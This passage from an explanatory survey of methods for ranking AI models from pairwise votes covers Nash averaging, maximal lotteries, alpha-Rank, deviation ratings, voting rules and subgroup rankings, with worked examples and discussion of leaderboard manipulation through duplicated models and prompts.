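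In the second case, the table is purely cyclic, meaning every model's average log-odds against the others is zero. All the models then get equal weight and tie. By the same theorem, equal weights occur only in a purely cyclic table.

Most real tables, including the running example, lie between these extremes, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that no formula covers them all. In the example, the score part puts A 49 points ahead of C and 63 ahead of B, but their Nash averages are equal. A cycle among the top models is enough to produce a tie, no matter how much their average results differ.

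### Maximal lotteries

The same construction appeared earlier in voting theory as maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed independently in 1984. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries that extends them to any two-player zero-sum game. Maximal lotteries usually use majority margins as payoffs instead of log-odds. The margin of i over j is the share of voters who prefer i minus the share who prefer j, so a 70% win rate is a margin of 0.4.

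In the running example, the margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights again follow the margin between the other two models, which gives 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C. Kreweras considered only which side had the majority, and that version treats every cycle of three alike:

| | Log-odds (Nash averaging) | Majority margins | Majority winner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
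| C | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) notes that Fishburn allowed any payoff that changes sign when the two options swap places. Log-odds meet this condition, so Nash averaging of pairwise comparisons belongs to Fishburn's family of methods.

Margins have a simpler interpretation than log-odds. Suppose a company answers 2/7 of its users' requests with A, 1/7 with B and 4/7 with C. Judges would prefer its answers to those of each of A, B and C alone in exactly 50% of comparisons, counting comparisons of a model with itself as draws. With the log-odds weights, B would win slightly more than half of its comparisons against the mix. Margins also stay finite when a model wins every vote, while log-odds become infinite.

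The choice of payoff makes little difference here, but it can matter in larger tables. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker cite a case in which the version based on margins and the version based only on majority winners give weight to entirely different options. They also prove that only the version with plain margins is always efficient. With any other payoff, some elections have a different mix that would suit some voters better and none worse.

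Maximal lotteries are Condorcet consistent, meaning that a Condorcet winner gets all the weight if one exists. This also holds when the payoffs are log-odds, since no mix of other models can beat a model with positive log-odds against each of them. Bradley-Terry ratings, however, can rank a Condorcet winner second.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind with two further properties. The first, population consistency, requires that if two groups of voters would each accept a given mix, the combined group accepts it too. The second, composition consistency, requires that the weights of other options not depend on how many clones an option has, and that clones share their weight according to how they compare with each other. If most voters prefer one clone to the other, the preferred one takes the whole share.

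They also show that no rule that names a set of winners without weighting them can have both properties. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends these results to elections with a finite number of voters, since the original theorem dealt only with fractions of an electorate.

The first property is useful to an operator who collects votes in batches. If the same mix is unbeatable in March and in April, and the votes are split between the two months in the same proportion for every pair, then the mix is also unbeatable in the combined data. This holds because averaging the two months' margins gives the combined margin. Nash averaging lacks this guarantee because it uses log-odds, which don't average in this way. An operator who starts from votes rather than another kind of score therefore has good reason to prefer margins.

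The theorem assumes that voters rank all the options, while a visitor to Arena compares only two answers. But Brandl, Brandt and Seedig note that maximal lotteries keep both properties when individual preferences are incomplete or even cyclic.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest publishing the set of models that get weight in at least one maximal lottery, which voting theorists call the bipartisan set or essential set. This set serves as a top tier within which the data do not identify a single winner. It is usually small. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig report that in simulated elections with up to 30 options, fewer than four got weight on average. They also cite evidence that most real elections have a Condorcet winner.

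Khalaf and colleagues computed the maximal lottery for a set of language models from Arena's votes, and all the weight went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading models in that data therefore did not form a cycle, which agrees with the small misfit that Xing and Bakshi and colleagues found in other Arena votes.

### Models against tasks, and the Atari result

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied their method to benchmarks, where models face tasks instead of each other. One player picks a mix of models to maximize the average score, and the other picks a mix of tasks to minimize it. A model's rating is its average score on the second player's mix of tasks. Adding copies of a task doesn't change the ratings either.

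As an example, they took published scores for 20 agents on 54 games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 video games that researchers use to test game-playing programs. Most of the agents were learning programs, and one was a human benchmark. They rescaled the scores on each game to run from 0 to 1 so that games with different point systems were comparable.

By simple average, the human benchmark scored 0.470 and came eighth, while the best program scored 0.755. Under Nash averaging, the human benchmark tied for first with four programs at 0.354 and had the largest weight of any agent, 0.328. Nash averaging put all the task weight on five games (Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge). On Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' average score was below 0.08.

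Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs only seemed to have surpassed humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. That was a reasonable warning in 2018, when programs still did badly on several games that people could play. But Nash averaging makes a tie at the top very likely, because all agents that receive weight must have the same rating. The tie shows that the human benchmark was still ahead on some games, but not that the programs and the human were equally good over the whole collection. The question is now historical, since in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set.

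### Ties for first place

A tie is little help to someone who has to choose one model. In the running example, it also discards the fact that A has a much better average win rate than B or C. Whether the tie is right depends on the purpose of the ranking. A is the better choice for a buyer who wants the model most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival. But it is harder to argue that A is the best of the three, because users who compare it directly with C tend to prefer C. The operator can show both facts by publishing the win-rate matrix with the tie.

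Ties should also be rare among models with distinct results. When comparisons between models have a Condorcet winner, that model gets all the weight and no other model can tie with it. The model-against-task version can still produce such ties. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to AgentBench, a benchmark that tests language models as agents in eight environments. GPT-4 came first in seven of them but tied with GPT-3.5-Turbo at 0.889, because most of the weight went to the one environment where GPT-4 was not first.

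### Sudden jumps

A very small change in the votes can greatly change a model's place in the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with three models, here called X, Y and Z, and a table of log-odds that becomes more transitive as a number ε grows. The log-odds are 1 + ε for X over Y, 1 + ε for Y over Z, and 1 − 2ε for Z over X. The models form a cycle until ε passes ½, when X also beats Z and becomes the Condorcet winner.

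| | ε just below ½ | ε just above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of X, Y, Z | about ½, 0, ½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Nash average of X, Y, Z | 0, 0, 0 | 0, about −1.5, about 0 |

As ε passes ½, Z's win rate against X falls from just above 50% to just below it. The other results barely change, but Y's rating drops by 1.5, or about 260 Elo points. Nash averaging has the same weakness in the running example, where B would drop from a tie for first to 147 points behind A if C's win rate against A fell from just above 50% to just below it.

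The theorem is only partly reassuring. If every log-odds in the estimated table is within some amount of its true value, no opponent can gain more than that amount, on average, against the estimated mix. So when the errors are small, the mix is nearly unbeatable even if its weights are far from the true ones. This guarantee is enough for a company dividing its traffic between models, but not for a leaderboard, whose readers look at the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues mention smoother approximations to the equilibrium, but these lose the protection against copies.

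### Judging models only against the strongest

If there is a Condorcet winner, Nash averaging rates every other model only by its results against that winner, which is the same as using the winner as a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C in 51% of comparisons, B and C tie for second, 7 Elo points behind A, even though B beats C in 90%. If A beat B in 52% instead, C would rank above B.

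Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the strongest models make poor baselines. This problem is likely to affect leaderboards more often than ties or jumps do, since most tables probably have a Condorcet winner. It doesn't affect first place, but it makes Nash averages a poor guide to the order below it.

Lanctot and colleagues offer a remedy called iterative maximal lotteries. The operator computes the maximal lottery, puts every model with nonzero weight in the top tier and removes those models. The operator then repeats the procedure for the next tier until no models are left. In the example above, A forms the first tier. B then beats C directly and forms the second. In the running example, all three models share the first tier.

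When they applied this to AgentBench, treating each environment as a voter that ranks the models, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner and formed the first tier alone. Each of the next five tiers also contained a single model, the Condorcet winner among those that remained. The seventh round split the weight between ChatGLM and text-bison-001. Unlike a list of Elo ratings or a single round of Nash averaging, these tiers show where the models have a clear order and where they don't.

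### Dependence on the pool

A model's rating can rise because another model joins the leaderboard. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two thirds of voters prefer the first option to the second, so the second has no weight in the maximal lottery. Adding a third option that loses to the second but beats the first creates a symmetric cycle, and the second option's weight rises from 0 to 1/3. In the running example, B is 147 Elo points behind A when they are the only models. Adding C brings B level with A, although no result between A and B has changed.

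Lanctot and colleagues found a similar effect in Atari data. Among eight programs, Nash averaging produced a four-way tie between A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow and a dueling network, and gave weight to only four of the 54 games. When they added a random player and a human benchmark, the human replaced the dueling network in the tie. Four games again had weight, but only Breakout was in both sets. When they treated the games as voters, Rainbow was the Condorcet winner with or without the two additions.

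Average win rates also depend on the pool, and they can change even when the added model is a copy of an existing one or loses to every other model. Nash averages change only when the new model at least matches the existing mix, and such a model usually provides real information about the leaders. Still, operators should not present a Nash average as a fixed property of a model. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on its data and recommend a varied pool.

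### Weights nobody chose

An operator who uses Nash averaging gives up control over which comparisons count. In the Atari test with eight programs, 50 of the 54 games had no influence on the ratings. On AgentBench, web shopping had 86.5% of the weight and household tasks had the rest, so the other six environments did not count. Few operators would choose those weights for a general ranking. They arise because the task player's weights are set to expose the models' weaknesses, whereas real users are not trying to make a model fail.

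The result also depends on how the operator scales the scores. Lanctot and colleagues point out that with raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to Skiing, where every agent receives a large negative score. Rescaling each game's scores to between 0 and 1 avoids this, but makes each score depend on the best and worst agents in the pool.

Both problems are less serious for pairwise comparisons, because the results are all win rates on the same scale and an unusual choice of weights cannot displace a Condorcet winner. A simple average also uses weights that nobody chose, since it gives a developer with ten entries ten times the influence of a developer with one. But if an operator knows how much each task matters, for instance that 40% of users want help with programming, it makes more sense to set the weights directly. Lanctot and colleagues prefer voting methods partly because those methods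 leave this decision to the evaluator.

Balduzzi and colleagues accept both points, writing that Nash averaging "removes control from the user" and may be too adversarial for some purposes. The method's guarantees also apply only to two-player games in which the players' interests are strictly opposed. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) develops a version for games with more players, such as one that treats prompts and models as separate players.

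### Noisy and missing results

The examples so far assume the operator knows the true win rates. With 100 votes per pair, C's observed win rate against A in the running example falls below 50% about 13% of the time. A would then usually appear to be the Condorcet winner and receive all the weight, and B's rating would drop. Even when the cycle remains visible, the weights are uncertain. If C won 60 of the 100 votes against A instead of 55, B's weight would rise from 0.14 to 0.24.

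Noise also weakens the protection against copies. Suppose a model's true win rate against a rival is 53%. With 100 votes, the rival has a 24% chance of appearing to win. If the rival's developer enters ten copies, each with its own 100 votes, the chance that at least one appears to win is 94%. The copies would get no weight under the true table, but under the observed table the better model may no longer rank first alone. Merging the votes of known copies before computing the mix avoids this.

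Identifying a Condorcet winner takes fewer votes than estimating the whole table. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) studies how many noisy samples are needed to find an equilibrium in which each player picks a single option. On a leaderboard, that option is the Condorcet winner. The number of samples depends only on the entries in the winner's row and column, and the paper's algorithm comes close to the theoretical minimum. An operator who can choose the next comparison should therefore concentrate on pairs that include the likely winner. The result does not apply when a cycle leaves no single model unbeatable.

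Missing pairs are a more serious problem, because any value the operator enters for them affects the result. Khalaf and colleagues enter a margin of zero, which treats two models that were never compared as equal. Suppose that A and C had never been compared in the running example. With a zero for that pair, the most even unbeatable mix would be half A and half C. C would tie for first, with B 38 Elo points behind, even though C's only known result is a loss to B.

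Filling the gap with the Bradley-Terry prediction would put A alone in first place, but that prediction assumes transitivity, an assumption the operator wanted to avoid. The safer choice is to compute the mix only for models that have all been compared with each other. On a large leaderboard, this would exclude many older models, but those are rarely close to first place.

The mix of users can change the result as much as noise does. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers rank three models consistently, while Spanish speakers' votes form a cycle. If the share of English speakers rises from 45% to 55%, the third model's weight falls from 48% to zero, even though neither group's preferences change. Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which protect against such shifts.

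An operator who still wants to use Nash averaging can measure how much these problems matter by resampling the votes and repeating the whole calculation a few thousand times. For each model, the operator should report how often it gets any weight and the range of its ratings. In the running example with 100 votes per pair, this would show that the three-way tie is common but far from certain, which you can't tell from the single set of zeros.

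## Equilibrium, evolutionary and voting-based rankings

Nash averaging leaves three models in a cycle tied for first. It also uses only the win-rate matrix, which pools results across prompts. Later methods change one or both of these. Alpha-Rank replaces Nash averaging's unbeatable mix of models with a simulated population. Equilibrium ratings and deviation ratings add the prompts to the game as a separate player. Voting methods treat each prompt or task as a voter, and several produce a full ranking even when majority preferences form a cycle.

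### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou et al., 2019) scores each model by how much time an evolving population would spend on it. Suppose 50 people all use model A. Very rarely, one of them switches at random to another model, say C. The users then compare results, and each may copy another's choice, with a higher chance if the other model wins more often. Random switches are so rare that C either spreads to all 50 users or dies out before the next switch, so the population as a whole moves from model to model.

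The chance that a newcomer takes over depends on its margin d, which is its win rate against the current model minus its loss rate. In a population of m users, the chance is

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd)),

or 1/m if the two models are equal. The operator calculates this for every ordered pair of models and divides by n − 1, because the newcomer is equally likely to be any of the other models. These numbers form a table of moves between models. The operator then solves for the long-run share of time on each model and sorts the models by it.

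The parameter α sets the strength of selection. When α is close to zero, users copy each other almost regardless of quality, and every newcomer has about the same 1/m chance. When α is large, a newcomer that beats the current model almost always takes over, and one that loses to it almost never does. With 50 users, the running example gives these shares of time:

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
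| 0.01 | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| 1 | 55% | 16% | 29% |
| 10 | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At α = 1, the population stays on A longest because only C can readily displace it, and C's margin over A is narrow. At α = 100, any majority is enough to displace a model, so the population moves around the cycle at a steady pace and the three models tie.

Omidshafiei and colleagues base the final ranking on a large α. They suggest starting with a small value and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. In the running example, the order is A, C, B at the first three settings, so an operator watching only the order would probably stop too early. Continuing until the shares settle is safer.

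Any finite α gives exactly one set of long-run shares, so two operators with the same table and settings will get the same scores. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of models, which is manageable even for the 427 models on the Text Arena. *OpenSpiel* (2019), an open-source library for research on games, includes an implementation.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it receives nearly all the time when α is large, and the scores then give very little information about the order of the other models. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, for example, the full version had the whole share. Among 56 training snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero, the final one had a share of 0.39 and the runner-up 0.22. A snapshot from 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

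A large α also discards the win margins, which makes the result sensitive to noise. If C's win rate against A fell from 51% to 49%, A's share at α = 100 would jump from about a third to nearly all. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) studies alpha-Rank when the win rates are only partly known.

Alpha-Rank has no protection against copies of a model. Suppose someone lists a second copy of C in the running example. With a large α, the population now leaves A twice as fast because either copy can displace it. B's share rises to 40%, while A and the two copies of C have 20% each. B would rank first although no model had changed. Nash averaging would still give a three-way tie.

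### Prompts as a third player

Anyone can submit prompts to an open leaderboard as often as they like, and removing duplicate models from the win-rate matrix does not correct for duplicate prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Siqi Liu, Ian Gemp and colleagues, proposes equilibrium ratings, which account for the prompts through a three-player game.

One player picks a prompt, and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model. The king scores between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers the king's answer to the rebel's. The rebel gets the opposite score, but loses a full point for picking the same model as the king. Without this penalty, both could settle on the same model, and the choice of prompt would make no difference. The prompt player's score is the size of the gap between the two answers, regardless of which is better,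 so this player looks for prompts that separate the models.

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their choice alone. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain, on average, by always picking that model instead of following the equilibrium. So no rating can be above zero, and every model the king uses at equilibrium has a rating of zero. If the win rates in the running example were the same on every prompt and the payoffs were majority margins, the king and the rebel would each have only one equilibrium strategy, and A, B and C would tie at zero.

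Real prompts usually produce many equilibria, which can give different ratings. In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes no difference which equilibrium each player follows, but with three players it can. In their test data, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which no player chooses at random and another 128 in which at least one does. To select one, they start with players who choose almost at random, gradually make them more responsive to their payoffs, and follow the equilibrium as it changes.

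Copies must not affect the starting point either. If a list contains one prompt about poetry and nine copies of a prompt about tax, choosing evenly from the list puts 90% of the weight on tax. Liu and colleagues therefore measure evenness across groups of prompts or models with the same payoffs, so each group gets the same weight however many copies it contains.

This protection requires many judgements because the game needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. The test described below used 17 models, 500 prompts and eight judgements per pair on each prompt, for a total of 544,000 judgements. Liu and colleagues say the calculation itself can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but would be difficult to scale further.

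### Chasing Elo and flooding the prompts

Liu and colleagues first used a simulation to show how the choice of rating might affect what developers build. Each simulated model had a level of ability in each of several independent skills, and each prompt tested some mixture of those skills. At every step, a developer added a model just good enough to take first place. In half of the settings, someone also added the best of 64 candidate prompts.

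When developers tried to raise their models' Elo ratings, the models' range of skills narrowed steadily over 32 runs. An Elo rating reflects average performance, so the fastest way to raise it was to improve the skill that the existing prompts tested most often. Adding the prompts that best separated the models increased the narrowing, because the models already differed most in that skill. When developers tried to raise equilibrium ratings instead, the models kept a broad range of skills. As the models improved in one skill, prompts that tested another became better at separating them and received more weight in the rating.

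The simulation shows how a leaderboard could narrow development, but it is not proof that one has. The simulated developers care only about first place and can improve any skill with the same effort. Real developers also have paying customers and internal tests, and improving a model's programming may also improve its mathematics.

The second test used answers from 17 language models to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers four times in each order. Before any manipulation, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first in both.

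Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Its Elo rank dropped sharply with 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank was still first with 500. When they selected the equilibrium with ordinary entropy instead of their own measure, the copies did change the ratings.

The top-ranked model was also the judge, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the ranking as an objective assessment. Any such bias matters less when comparing the two rating methods, since both used the same judgements.

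Exact copies are the easiest attack to resist, since the method guarantees that they have no effect. A real attacker would probably paraphrase the prompts. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues changed the payoffs of the copied prompts by random amounts of up to 0.01, and the equilibrium ranking shifted only gradually, even with 1,000 such copies. But 0.01 is a small change on a scale from −1 to 1, and a paraphrase that reversed the judge's verdict would change the payoff far more.

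### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings*, by Luke Marris and colleagues, avoids having to select an equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a prompt and two models from a known joint distribution and recommends one to each player. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice. A model's deviation gain is the change in payoff from always picking that model, and prompts have deviation gains too.

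The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Find a distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Give that gain as a rating to every model or prompt that cannot go below it, and fix it.
3. Repeat for the remaining models and prompts until all have ratings.

Each round is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly, and the number of rounds is at most the total number of choices across all players. Several distributions may produce the same gains, but the operator doesn't need to choose among them because the ratings are the gains.

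This is also why copies have no effect. Copying a model adds a condition identical to an existing one and new ways to divide probability between the two copies, but neither changes which gains are possible. The same holds for prompts. Marris and colleagues also prove a property they call mixture invariance. For example, a service that randomly sends half of its requests to A and half to B would get the average of their two ratings and leave all other ratings unchanged.

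In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings equal Nash averages, apart from a constant. The three models in the running example therefore tie again. The method also preserves dominance, so a model that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating.

Marris and colleagues could not apply the method to Arena's votes, because each Arena prompt compares only two models and the method needs results for all of them. They instead used August 2024 scores from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Each model player's payoff was its model's score on the chosen task minus the other model's score, and the task player received the absolute difference.

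GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. A breakdown by task showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at generating code, Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising and GPT-4o at a word puzzle called Connections. Average scores and Elo ratings gave almost the same order as each other, and neither showed the tie. These models are now several generations old, but the same breakdown would work for current ones.

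### Should repeated prompts count?

Ignoring repetition does not always improve a ranking. Suppose 90% of prompts are about programming, and judges always rank the models A, B, C on them. Another 5% are about fiction, where the ranking is always B, C, A, and the last 5% are factual questions, where it is always C, A, B. A beats B in 95% of comparisons and C in 90%. If the prompts within each subject are copies of each other and every win has the same size, deviation ratings treat the three subjects equally, and the models tie. That tie would mislead a buyer whose users mostly write programs.

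A method that ignores repetition can also give a single unusual prompt great influence. Suppose A beats B on 500 copies of one prompt, and someone adds one new prompt on which B beats A just as clearly. B's average win rate would be 0.2%, but its deviation rating would rise to equal A's. An attacker may therefore gain a lot by finding a prompt that nobody has tried, though submitting it again would add nothing. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found in the Arena-Hard test that a small number of prompts had most of the influence on the equilibrium ratings.

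Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging takes away evaluators' control over how much each task counts, and the same objection applies here. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that counting repeats suits an election better than an open leaderboard. Identical ballots in an election should each count, whereas identical prompts on a website may all come from one visitor.

The right view depends on where the prompts come from. If they are a fair sample of what a product's users ask, the number of times a question appears is informative, and a weighted average is the better choice. If anyone can submit prompts and the operator cannot tell who they are, repetition is much weaker evidence of demand. As a compromise, an operator can merge obvious duplicates, divide the remaining prompts into subjects and publish the weight of each subject.

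### Tasks and prompts as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, by Lanctot and colleagues, treats each task as a voter that ranks the models by their scores on it, so scores on different tasks need no common scale. On a preference leaderboard, each comparison is a ballot that ranks only two models. The leaderboard's operator combines the ballots with a voting rule chosen for its properties.

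Several voting rules need only the table of pairwise results. The Borda count ranks models by average win rate when every pair has the same number of votes. Copeland's rule ranks models by how many rivals each one beats. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any result that would complete a cycle. In the running example, it accepts A over B, then B over C, and skips C over A.

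Schulze's rule compares chains of wins, each of which is as strong as its weakest win. A beats B with 70% of the votes and B beats C with 60%, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 60%. C's direct win over A has a strength of 55%, so A ranks above C. Kemeny-Young tries every possible order and keeps the one that contradicts the fewest votes. With 100 votes per pair, the order A, B, C contradicts 125 votes, and the next best, C, A, B, contradicts 135.

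| Rule | Running example | Condorcet winner always first | Resists clones of models | Population consistent | Computing time for n models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A, C, B | no | no | yes | n |
| Copeland | tie | yes | no | no | n² |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | yes | yes | no | n³ |
| Schulze | A, B, C | yes | yes | no | n³ |
| Kemeny-Young | A, B, C | yes | no | no | n! |
| Maximal lotteries | A, B and C share the weight | yes | yes | yes | polynomial |

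The properties and computing times come from Lanctot and colleagues. No deterministic rule can guarantee both population consistency and first place for a Condorcet winner, so an operator who wants a definite winner has to give up one of them. Maximal lotteries have both properties because they output a set of weights.

Resistance to clones also matters in practice. If someone entered five copies of C in the running example, Kemeny-Young would move A from first place to last, because the copies' five narrow majorities over A would together outweigh A's single large majority over B. Ranked pairs and Schulze would still put A first.

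Iterative maximal lotteries sort models into tiers and can also give a full ranking. Lanctot and colleagues number the tiers from the bottom, starting at zero, and score each model by adding its weight to its tier number. On AgentBench, where 25 models formed 17 tiers, GPT-4 scored 17.00 and Claude 16.00. ChatGLM and text-bison-001 shared a tier and scored 10.56 and 10.43.

A whole-number score therefore means that a model beat every model below it, and a fractional score usually means that it shared a tier. The order within a tier is less meaningful. In the running example, all three models share one tier, with scores of 0.29 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.57 for C. These scores would put C first, but a model's weight does not measure its quality. The operator should publish the tiers and leave the models within each one unordered.

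The choice of voting rule often makes little difference to which program ranks first. Lanctot and colleagues compared nine voting rules on eight programs playing 54 Atari games, and all nine ranked Rainbow first. Only A3C changed position relative to the others. It came second under plurality, which counts only first places, and fifth under Borda, because it was the best program on 12 games but did poorly on many others.

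With a human benchmark and a random player added, the human came first under plurality, with 19 games, and seventh under Copeland. Plurality counts the games on which a player ranks first, while Copeland counts the rivals that a player beats on a majority of games. The two rules therefore give opposite answers to whether programs have overtaken people on these games.

Voting rules also discard the size of each win. A model may rank second on a task's ballot whether it misses first place by a point or fails the task completely. Marris and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage of voting. It discards useful information on benchmarks with meaningful scores, but not on a leaderboard like Arena, where voters say only which answer is better.

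### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Kemeny-Young is too slow for a large leaderboard. Even 16 models have about 21 trillion possible orders. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it by giving each model a numerical rating θ and minimising

Σ N(i, j) × σ((θ(j) − θ(i)) / τ),

where N(i, j) is the number of votes for model i over model j, the sum covers all ordered pairs, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each vote adds almost nothing if the ratings agree with it by a wide gap, and almost 1 if they contradict it by a wide gap. The total is therefore close to the number of contradicted votes. The temperature τ controls how wide a gap has to be.

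In a Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for a contradicted vote keeps growing as the rating gap between the two models widens, so a few heavy defeats can pull a model down the ranking. In Soft Condorcet Optimization, the penalty never exceeds 1. Suppose two voters rank three models A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, but A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six. Elo ranks A first, while Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks C first.

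Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner has the highest permitted rating at the true minimum. Raising its rating reduces the total because it gets more votes than each rival in their head-to-head comparison. The running example has no Condorcet winner, and the method gives the order A, B, C, as Kemeny-Young does, provided the permitted range of ratings is wide compared with τ.

The guarantee depends on finding the true minimum, but the usual method, gradient descent, can stop at a local one. In tests on a public archive of elections and other rankings, it put the Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of cases in every size group up to 500 options, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500. An exact alternative can take exponential time and became numerically unstable with as few as five options. On a large leaderboard, the operator should check directly whether any model beats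 all the others, which takes only one pass through the table.

Soft Condorcet Optimization can also handle missing comparisons. Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments of four-player contests among 20 players with known skill. When at least 59% of pairs had never met, the method recovered the true order better than Elo or the other voting rules. Because the simulated players had a true order, this result does not show how well the method handles missing data and cycles together.

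They also tested predictions on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. The best version of the method misordered an average of 8.05 of the 21 pairs of players in each game, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland, a small gain of about 1.4 percentage points. An earlier test by the same group found Copeland clearly better than Elo on this dataset, so the comparison between those two seems to depend on details of the fit.

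### Choosing a method

These methods are still more common in research than on public leaderboards. Arena's main rankings used a Bradley-Terry fit in 2026, and it is unclear whether any other public leaderboard has adopted one of these methods. In research, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used alpha-Rank to rank 16 candidates within each game, then treated each game as a voter and combined the rankings with Soft Condorcet Optimization.

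None of the methods in this section is suitable for predicting a particular match-up, because their scores do not translate into win rates. If the two models have met often enough, the win rate from those meetings is the best guide (45% for A against C in the running example). If they have rarely or never met, a Bradley-Terry prediction is a reasonable substitute, and a model with a cyclic term is worth trying when there are many votes per pair.

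A buyer who has to pick one model should first weight the prompts to match their own use. If a Condorcet winner exists on those prompts, it is the natural choice. If the leading models form a cycle, ranked pairs resists clones and is easy to explain, since it sets aside only the narrowest results. It would choose A in the running example, but the buyer, especially one who already uses C, should know that users prefer C to A in 55% of direct comparisons.

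The top tier of the iterative maximal lotteries is a good starting point for a shortlist, which doesn't need a single winner. The operator can resample the votes to see which other models often enter that tier. If all the models have answered the same prompts, deviation ratings can also show which tasks each leading model does best. This is useful to a company that can send different requests to different models.

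The best method for resisting manipulation depends on what an attacker can add. Maximal lotteries, ranked pairs and Schulze protect against extra copies of a model. Equilibrium and deviation ratings also protect against copies of prompts, but they need every model's answer to every prompt and may give too much influence to a rare prompt. An operator who cannot collect all these answers can limit the number of votes per visitor and merge repeated prompts before fitting any rating. None of these methods can correct a biased judge or detect false votes on genuine prompts, because both change the win rates.

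## Ranking when groups of users disagree

A pooled win rate is an average over groups of users, weighted by how many votes each group cast. In the running example, C beats A in 55% of comparisons. C could be winning 61% of comparisons among English speakers, who cast 70% of the votes, and only 41% among everyone else. C would then be the better choice for English speakers, but A would be better for everyone else. An operator who suspects this can rank the models separately for each group. But each of these rankings is based on fewer votes, so they can differ by chance even when the groups have the same preferences.

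### Splitting the votes and testing the split

The possible groups depend on what the operator records. Arena's public release of votes from April to July 2025 includes each prompt's language and tags for the type of task, but it doesn't identify the voters. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind these 135,634 votes into 400 narrow topics and grouped those into 53 categories. Using narrower topics widened the confidence intervals, so more pairs of models could not be separated.

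About 30% of the prompts were about programming, so the pooled ranking gives programming a weight that many users would not choose. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users set the weight of each category and see how the ranking changes.

Suppose the operator has 100 votes between C and A, 70 of them from English speakers. The 20-point difference between the two groups has a standard error of 11 points, so it could be due to chance. With 617 votes, the number needed to establish C's overall majority, the same 20-point difference would be more than four standard errors.

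Testing every pair in this way would produce many false alarms. A permutation test checks the whole table at once:

1. Fit one set of Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes and a separate set to each group, and record how much the separate scores improve the log-likelihood.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the votes for each pair of models. This keeps every pair's win rate and every group's number of votes, but removes any link between group and preference.
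3. Repeat the fits on the shuffled data a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that improve the log-likelihood at least as much as the real groups do.

A low p-value shows that the groups differ, but not that separate rankings would be more accurate. To check that, the operator can fit a pooled ranking and separate group rankings to 80% of the votes, then compare their log loss on the rest. If the pooled ranking predicts a small group's remaining votes better than the group's own ranking does, the group's ranking is too noisy to publish.

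Partial pooling is a compromise between one ranking for everyone and a separate ranking for each group. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, and grouped them by age, ethnicity and politics. Each of the 22 groups made about 1,850 to 2,640 comparisons, which is only five to seven per pair of models if spread evenly. Their statistical model therefore gives each language model one overall score and a small adjustment for each group, and shrinks the adjustments towards zero unless the comparisons support them. It then weights the groups by their shares in the census, so the overall ranking describes the population rather than the participants.

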